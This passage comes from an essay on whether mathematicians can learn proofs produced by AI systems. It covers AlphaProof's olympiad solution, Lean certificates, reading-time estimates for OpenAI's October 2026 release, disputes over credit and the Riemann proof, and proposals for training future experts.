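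Games also have a fixed goal, so a Go player who copies a good move benefits at once and can work out the reason later. A mathematician gains nothing by copying a definition without knowing what to do with it. And the grandmasters had spent their lives playing the same game as AlphaZero, while nobody would have that kind of experience with a new branch of mathematics.

Asvin G. also claims that current AI systems keep their concepts fixed while working on a problem, and so can't take Euler's step. Taken literally, that seems too strong, because a language model can write down a definition halfway through its reasoning and use it in the next paragraph. This doesn't show that it can find a definition as good as Euler's.

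### A machine's choice that people can follow

Venkatesh gives a small example of learning from a machine's unfamiliar choice. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in Lean, solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n.

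The only answer is a = b = 1. Here is what happens with a = 2 and b = 3.

| n | 2ⁿ + 3 | 3ⁿ + 2 | Greatest common divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 83 | 1 |
| 5 | 35 | 245 | 35 |
| 6 | 67 | 731 | 1 |

Venkatesh usually looks at remainders on division by a prime, because he can then divide and take logarithms much as in school algebra and reuse what he already knows. This led him to the primes that divide ab + 1, and he finished with a separate argument about powers of 2. AlphaProof immediately used remainders on division by ab + 1 itself, which usually isn't prime. Venkatesh does not know why it did this, and says he feels some mental stress because ordinary division fails for such numbers.

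The choice of ab + 1 works well. When you divide the powers of a and b by ab + 1, the remainders repeat in cycles, so there is a number k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1. For a = 2 and b = 3, you divide by 7, and k is 6. One step before the end of a cycle, such as at n = 5 in this example, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, because aⁿ and −b both leave remainder 1 after you multiply them by a, and the same holds with a and b swapped. If the greatest common divisor never changes for large n, ab + 1 must therefore divide both numbers for every large n. But at the end of a cycle aⁿ leaves remainder 1, so ab + 1 must divide 1 + b, which is possible only if a is 1. The same argument shows that b is 1.

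Venkatesh says a trained number theorist can easily move between the two approaches. The example is only a competition problem, and both approaches use remainders, which are a very old idea. But it shows that an approach can be easy to learn even if people wouldn't naturally choose it.

### Why it shouldn't be impossible

If a machine published a new branch in Lean, every definition would lead back, through other definitions, to axioms that people already accept. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between ideas that people can follow but were unlikely to think of and distinctions for which people have no concept at all. Lean rules out the second kind, because a definition in Lean is a finite text in a language that people designed, and in principle they can find out exactly what it says. They might still never learn why it was useful to the machine.

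Even people who lack a concept may still learn it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian speakers use separate words for lighter and darker blue, where English has just "blue". English speakers can see the difference and learn the words.

But you can know exactly what a definition means without being able to think with it. David Hilbert is supposed to have said that geometry should still work if you replaced points, lines and planes with tables, chairs and beer glasses. Venkatesh points out that the two versions are mathematically equivalent, but nobody could learn geometry from the second. Unfolding definitions can also make a proof harder to understand. The topologist Friedhelm Waldhausen once apologised for the abstract language in a paper, and invited readers to translate a proof out of it and then try to explain the translated version to somebody else.

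A more general argument comes from Alan Turing, who based his model of a computer on a person working with pencil and paper. A person with enough paper and time could check anything a computer can check by following rules. This is a good reason to think that a person could follow any certified proof step by step, but it doesn't show that they would understand the proof or finish checking it within a lifetime.

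History is better evidence that people could learn to use a new theory. Mathematicians rewrote algebra several times in the twentieth century. Heinrich Weber's generation had emphasised equations and calculations. Emmy Noether concentrated on structures instead, and Grothendieck and others later changed the language again. The changes were painful. In 1944 André Weil compared the private languages of some mathematicians to the Tower of Babel, and in 1957 a reviewer called it "downright unfair" to teach a younger generation one of the new constructions without explanation.

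Students now routinely learn Noether's approach. According to Venkatesh, Brian Conrad has said that nobody should ever again have to read Weil's book on the foundations of algebraic geometry, because Grothendieck's version should be enough. So people can learn a theory without going through every stage of its development. These rewritings are only a partial guide to machine mathematics, though, because people wrote them for other people and were available to teach the new versions.

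### A proof in an old language

Learning can also fail when the language is human and fairly recent. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved Gauss's famous problem of which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation into primes. There are nine, and the last involves √−163. Unique factorisation in that system is the reason n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39.

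Heegner used functions from a textbook that Weber published in the early 1900s. By 1952 most number theorists preferred a function called j, which is more elegant in theory but gives much uglier numbers. The value of Weber's function f at √−11 solves the first equation below, and the value of j at the same point solves the second.

```
f:   x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0
j:   x³ − 1,122,662,608x² + 270,413,882,112x − 653,249,011,576,832 = 0
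```

Mathematicians disregarded Heegner's proof until after his death in 1965. They went back to it only after others had proved the theorem, and found that his argument was essentially right. Venkatesh gives several possible reasons for the neglect: Weber's book contained some imprecise statements, Heegner was an outsider, and the explicit style of the proof had gone out of fashion. It's impossible to say how much each of these mattered. Still, experts missed an essentially correct solution to a famous problem, even though it was written in mathematical language that their teachers' generation could have read.

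A machine's proof would at least arrive with a certificate, which neither Heegner's readers nor Shinichi Mochizuki's had.

### Ruelle's visitor

In 2000 the mathematical physicist David Ruelle imagined discussing mathematics with a visitor from outer space. He wanted to know how much of mathematics comes from the peculiarities of the human brain. Gamburd summarises Ruelle's answer as saying that human mathematics is "a labyrinth of ideas" limited by how much a person can remember.

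People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they look for short statements and for lemmas they can use as single steps. A being that could remember a million facts perfectly might have little use for either. It might define an object by a table of a million entries that follow no simple pattern, and see at a glance how the entries affect one another. A person could look up any entry and check any calculation, but would never grasp the whole object or develop an intuition for what it does.

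This is the strongest argument that some mathematics is impossible for people to learn. It applies only to understanding a theory and using its ideas, since a person with enough time could still follow every step. It also holds only if the mathematics is incompressible, so that no better definition would help. Nobody knows whether a machine's theory would be incompressible, since machines also need concepts to solve hard enough problems.

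The limits of human memory also depend on the tools people have. Asvin G. asks readers to try multiplying XLVII by MCXII. A child can work this out on paper when it is written as 47 × 1,112, so modern notation made the calculation easy without any change in the human brain.

Noam Chomsky has suggested a more direct argument for a limit on what people can learn. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, and people presumably have blind spots of their own. That is reasonable, but a person who doesn't understand a machine's definition can still write it down and ask for an example, which a rat can't do.

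### Two mathematicians who can't understand each other

Venkatesh uses a thought experiment to explore how concepts could change once machines do more of the work. People use concepts to save mental effort, and machines save mental effort too. In one of his papers, he and his co-authors built an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He says they would not have built the theory if a machine could have determined the sign. Concepts invented to avoid long calculations may fall out of use, and people may adopt others because they are useful for communicating with machines.

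Venkatesh thinks this could go so far that a mathematician of today and one of the near future would find each other "almost mutually unintelligible", at least without great effort. Both mathematicians are human, so if the later one has learned the new concepts, people can learn them. His thought experiment is therefore about how much work it takes to move from one system to another, and he does not claim that anyone would find it impossible. He sets aside whether a machine could reach mathematics beyond human comprehension, because he cares about what happens to people.

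The amount of work could still be too much. Suppose that each concept in a machine's branch depends on the one before and takes a person a month to get used to. A chain of 40 concepts would take a little over three years, about as long as a short doctorate. A chain of 600 would take 50 years. These numbers are invented, and a good teacher might find a way to skip most of the chain, as Grothendieck's readers can skip Weil. But if nobody finds a shortcut, no one person could learn the last concepts in a very long chain, even if each step were easy.

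Motivation would be a problem much sooner. Students accept a strange definition because a teacher tells them what it is for, or because they have seen it solve a problem they care about. Each of the 600 concepts might be useful only for questions that arise from the others. A person could learn the first few dozen correctly and have no reason to go on.

Examples could help people learn mathematics invented by a machine. Venkatesh and his colleagues developed much of a theory of objects called hyperspherical varieties before they could define them. They worked from examples, ways of making new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have. They later found five axioms, which were easier to explain to outsiders but less intuitive. Venkatesh compares axioms to a spore, which contains everything needed but comes to life only if the listener makes an effort.

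A machine that published only its definitions and proofs would leave people to work out for themselves how to understand them. It could also teach through examples. The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples alone, and a machine could produce as many examples of a new mathematical object as people needed. It could also answer questions about them. Aaron Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, reported in August that he thought talking to language models had begun that year to improve his understanding of mathematics, on balance, but that the effect was still fairly small.

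## Will anyone have the time and the reason to learn machine proofs?

Learning from a machine takes time that a person could spend on their own research, even if the machine answers questions well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical papers by an unreleased model. One person could not read them all carefully in ten years.

### 722 papers in one day

News reports counted the papers differently, and OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the company's public repository opened with 722 manuscripts in 372 "families". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and even a second proof of the same thing. So neither number is a count of the open problems the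 model solved. OpenAI's outside advisers said "hundreds", without endorsing the proofs.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Liu also lists 11 OpenAI preprints in which a checking program he works on found mistakes. He picked them to show what the program can do, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

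According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI's August release had ten results in 249 pages, or about 25 pages each. The October papers may be longer on average, since some run to 170 or 200 pages, so the table estimates reading time for averages of both 25 and 50 pages. It uses the same reading rates as the earlier table for human proofs.

| Average length | Total pages | Fast: 40 pages a day | Slow: 5 pages a day | Refereeing: 1 page a day |
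|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pages | About 18,000 | 2 years | 14 years | 72 years |
| 50 pages | About 36,000 | 4 years | 29 years | 144 years |

These are years of full-time work by people who already know the field, with one reader for each paper. Papers in the same family overlap, which should save some time, but bad writing will add some. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

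Explaining a paper to others takes longer than reading it. Lei and Ren needed about two months to rewrite OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. If both of them worked on it full time, they covered about two pages a day. At that pace, rewriting the October release would take 36 to 72 expert-years.

There is no reliable count of active specialists, so it is hard to say how many people could share this work. As a very rough guide, more than 7,000 people signed a statement by 25 Fields medallists within a week of its publication on 11 September. If each of them read for one working week, they would put in 140 expert-years, nearly enough to referee the whole release at 50 pages a paper. But some signatories may not be mathematicians, and a number theorist can't referee a paper on operator algebras. If a research area with only 12 specialists received five 50-page papers, refereeing them would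 take each specialist about a month.

So people could probably cope with one release like this if they wanted to, but a steady supply would be much harder to keep up with. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while a person needs five hours just to skim 25 pages at the fast rate. If the company published this much every month, it would take between 170 and 350 people, reading full time at the slow rate, to keep up.

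Mathematicians have never read everything, though. According to Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, most theorems have a few dozen readers before people forget them. People also write proofs that few colleagues could get through. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, says that the complete proof in his work on the stability of black holes is well over 2,000 pages long. Readers have always had to choose which proofs to read, and the October release mainly makes that choice harder.

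AI can help with the choice. Xie had an AI go through 38 of the most prominent families, usually picking out up to three lemmas or constructions in each and searching for earlier versions of them. Each entry gives a specialist a place to start. Xie calls the judgments of novelty provisional and didn't compile any of the Lean code, so the survey can guide reading but doesn't establish that the proofs are correct.

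### Who gets the credit?

Gamburd points out that publishing a theorem used to announce the result, identify who had contributed, and show that they understood it, all at once. With a machine proof, the result is public before anyone starts to learn the proof, and the October manuscripts name only "OpenAI" as author. People still need to understand the proof, but mathematicians earn most of their reputation by being first.

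One of the October papers claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", but nobody gives a Fields Medal for explaining such a proof. Anyone who started learning it on the day it came out had only about six weeks before Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis made the theorem obsolete. The method may still be useful, but a young mathematician looking for a job can't easily risk learning a proof that could become obsolete so soon.

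Some people have already changed their plans because of this. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős's problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that if he wanted to finish his projects and have them be his, "now is the time". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, Tristan Buckmaster said the October release had wiped out the whole research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. Some of them also feared that they had helped to produce the results by using AI tools, and might talk less openly about their work. That would make machine proofs harder to learn, because people learn long proofs largely by talking to each other.

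Liu thinks the community should start valuing the people who understand and explain a machine's solution above those who used the AI to find it, and far above those who built the AI. He builds such systems himself, so the ranking doesn't favor him. But it is one person's opinion, and it would change what people work on only if hiring committees and journals shared it.

Mathematicians still have a selfish reason to read machine proofs, because they can use the tools in them to prove new theorems and get credit for those theorems. One of OpenAI's papers shows that a circuit with only three layers of AND and OR gates must be very large to do a certain task. Xie reports using a lemma from that paper to prove, in a separate manuscript, a similar result for any fixed number of layers. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol had the same reason to study OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction.

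This suggests that mathematicians will take useful lemmas from machine proofs fairly quickly, because the lemmas can lead to their own new papers. Complete explanations will probably stay rare except for the most famous theorems, because they help everyone else but bring little reward to the people who write them.

### How would anyone become an expert?

The people who read machine proofs today learned their subject by working on problems themselves. Park says this training takes ten to fifteen years, much of it spent as an apprentice to experts. A doctoral student traditionally needs an unsolved problem that is just within reach, and an AI can now solve that kind of problem in an afternoon. If such problems run out, there may be fewer experts in 15 years, and so fewer people able to read the proofs.

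Students already learn a great deal from textbook exercises with known answers. Open problems matter to them partly because they can't look up the answer, and partly because solving one can earn a doctorate. Universities could also give doctorates for explaining machine proofs, and writing a good explanation would test a student's understanding. But this work might not teach students to cope with being stuck for months on a statement that may be false.

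Students also have to believe that the training is worth it. Klainerman says many younger researchers wonder whether to stay in mathematics. He blames some of this on confident forecasts, such as the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman's prediction in July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years. Klainerman calls that irresponsible. But people choosing a career need honest forecasts, so damage to morale isn't a good reason to withhold one that might be right.

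Park's main fear is that, because machines can find and check proofs, administrators may conclude that they no longer need to pay people to understand them. Departments were already vulnerable. In 2023 West Virginia University voted to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics to help close a budget deficit.

He proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions at mathematical institutes for people who work through major machine proofs. Residents would simplify a proof and extract its ideas, and the institute would expect an explanation from them rather than a publication. By the estimates above, 36 to 72 one-year residencies could cover the entire October release, and a handful could cover the proofs that matter most. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. That could be a start, but a workshop lasts a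 week and learning one of these proofs takes months.

### What the statements and rules ask for

In their statement, the Fields medallists treat understanding as the purpose of mathematics. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They also call the goals of the AI companies and the mathematical community "severely misaligned". ABC Color's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026) reports that they do not reject AI, but object to companies using famous problems as a contest between models. It also reports their warning that ever faster claims, true or false, make it harder to check results, spot new methods and connect them with earlier work.

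Terence Tao, one of the 25, regretted that there was no time for a consultation like the one behind the Leiden Declaration, another public statement open for signatures. Tao (2026) explains in his introduction to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the group thought the matter too urgent to wait. Timothy Gowers did not sign, and published a post explaining why.

A newer group, the Association for Human Mathematics, has gone further by asking researchers to stop working with OpenAI. The group called the October release a display of power rather than scholarship, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

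OpenAI responded to the medallists by setting up an independent advisory group, which is now at the Institute for Advanced Study. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group has urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power they used, and avoid turning proofs into marketing. In October OpenAI disclosed the computing power but not the prompts or the model's name. It has said that the group will not advise it on how fast to go.

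A company that publishes a proof at once gives everyone the same chance to read it, but has no time to make it readable. The medallists worry more about the large number of unexplained results, while the advisers' recommendations deal more with secrecy. A company could address both concerns by publishing quickly and then paying people to explain the proofs.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's conditions for its prizes (publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance) don't mention understanding. That omission hardly mattered when mathematicians could accept a proof only after some of them had followed it, but they can now accept one because Lean has checked it. Because of the two-year wait, nobody can collect the prize for the Riemann hypothesis before late 2028. This gives people some time to explain the proof, but the current rules don't require anyone to.

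### Should acceptance wait for an explanation?

Gamburd's essay makes the best case for yes. He argues that since the Enlightenment, mathematics has been the great example of knowledge that nobody has to take on authority, because anyone patient enough can follow the proof. He doesn't object to certificates themselves, but a certificate shows only that the theorem follows from the axioms, without explaining why the proof takes the steps it does.

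He also points out that nothing in an AI's training favours readable proofs, because the reward comes only from the proof checker. If journals and prize committees accept certified proofs without an explanation, AI companies will have even less reason to provide one. Delaying acceptance until a proof is explained would give readers some influence.

Gamburd says that for three centuries, apart from a few contested exceptions, some mathematician understood every certified result. That is roughly true of the community as a whole, but individuals have long relied on proofs they hadn't read, and for the quasithin groups everyone relied on a proof that didn't exist. Anybody with enough computing power can run the Lean check without trusting OpenAI or Anthropic. This too is a kind of freedom from authority, although they learn much less from it than they would from following the argument.

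The argument for valuing certified truth by itself is that people can use it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". If the hypothesis were certified, they could drop that condition without understanding the proof. Refusing to accept the hypothesis until somebody explains it would mean ignoring excellent reasons to believe it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends machine proofs on different grounds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he says that what counts as understanding changes over time and already includes the classification of finite simple groups, which no one person can fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and he doesn't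 think that is necessarily bad.

The comparison is fair only up to a point. The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups each understood part of the proof because they had written it. When an AI writes a proof, people who can learn its parts have to be found afterwards, and they need jobs that leave them time to read. So Nguyen's answer works only if mathematicians solve the problems of credit and training.

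Brian Conrad of Stanford University told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to publish an argument he had not yet mastered, Hindustan Times reports. His objection is understandable, because readers expect an author to have done the first round of work and to be able to answer their questions. Alpöge conceded in a footnote that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", and later wrote that he should have cleaned up the code before posting it. If everybody did this, people who find proofs would get the fame and leave the hard work to others.

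Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, shares some of this view. He tells his students that the goal is understanding, and that mathematics is not a race to prove something first by pressing buttons. But he defended Alpöge, using Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. Calegari said that Alpöge had found the book containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and did not claim to have written it in the usual sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. He also agreed with Tsimerman that people who do mathematics for personal glory are in the wrong place or time, while those who do it to understand have much to look forward to.

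### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Conrad and Calegari's disagreement is partly factual, because it concerns the effects of an early release. Luke Sernau's team shortened the Riemann code within days, and people outside Anthropic soon produced outlines and prose versions. This supports Calegari, since outsiders could not have explained a proof they had never seen. But Sernau's team also works at Anthropic. If Alpöge had asked them first and waited a week, readers might have been spared 17 million lines, though waiting until he understood everything could have taken years.

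They also disagree about what an author owes readers, which evidence can't settle. Someone could accept that releasing the Riemann proof early got it explained sooner and still think that authors should understand what they publish.

The dispute about acceptance is partly over what "accept" means. Accepting a theorem can mean believing it and using it, or giving somebody a prize and closing the question. Mathematicians could do the first as soon as a proof is certified and postpone the second until someone has explained it. This would keep most of what Gamburd wants to protect without asking anyone to doubt a sound proof. People with different values could still disagree about how much it is worth to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. James Maynard told The New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true," though he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof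 was correct.

Liu raises another question of values when he says that the advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians may diverge. He would aim for the first, but he still wants to protect mathematicians who prefer to work without AI, because they might be needed in the long run. People who value human understanding for its own sake would want to protect these mathematicians even if they were never needed.

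Anyone who hopes that people will read these proofs needs to know whether students can become experts without unsolved problems of their own. Universities could gather some evidence within a few years by comparing doctoral students who explain machine proofs with students who work on open problems. But if Park is right about how long the training takes, students who begin now won't be fully trained until between 2036 and 2041.
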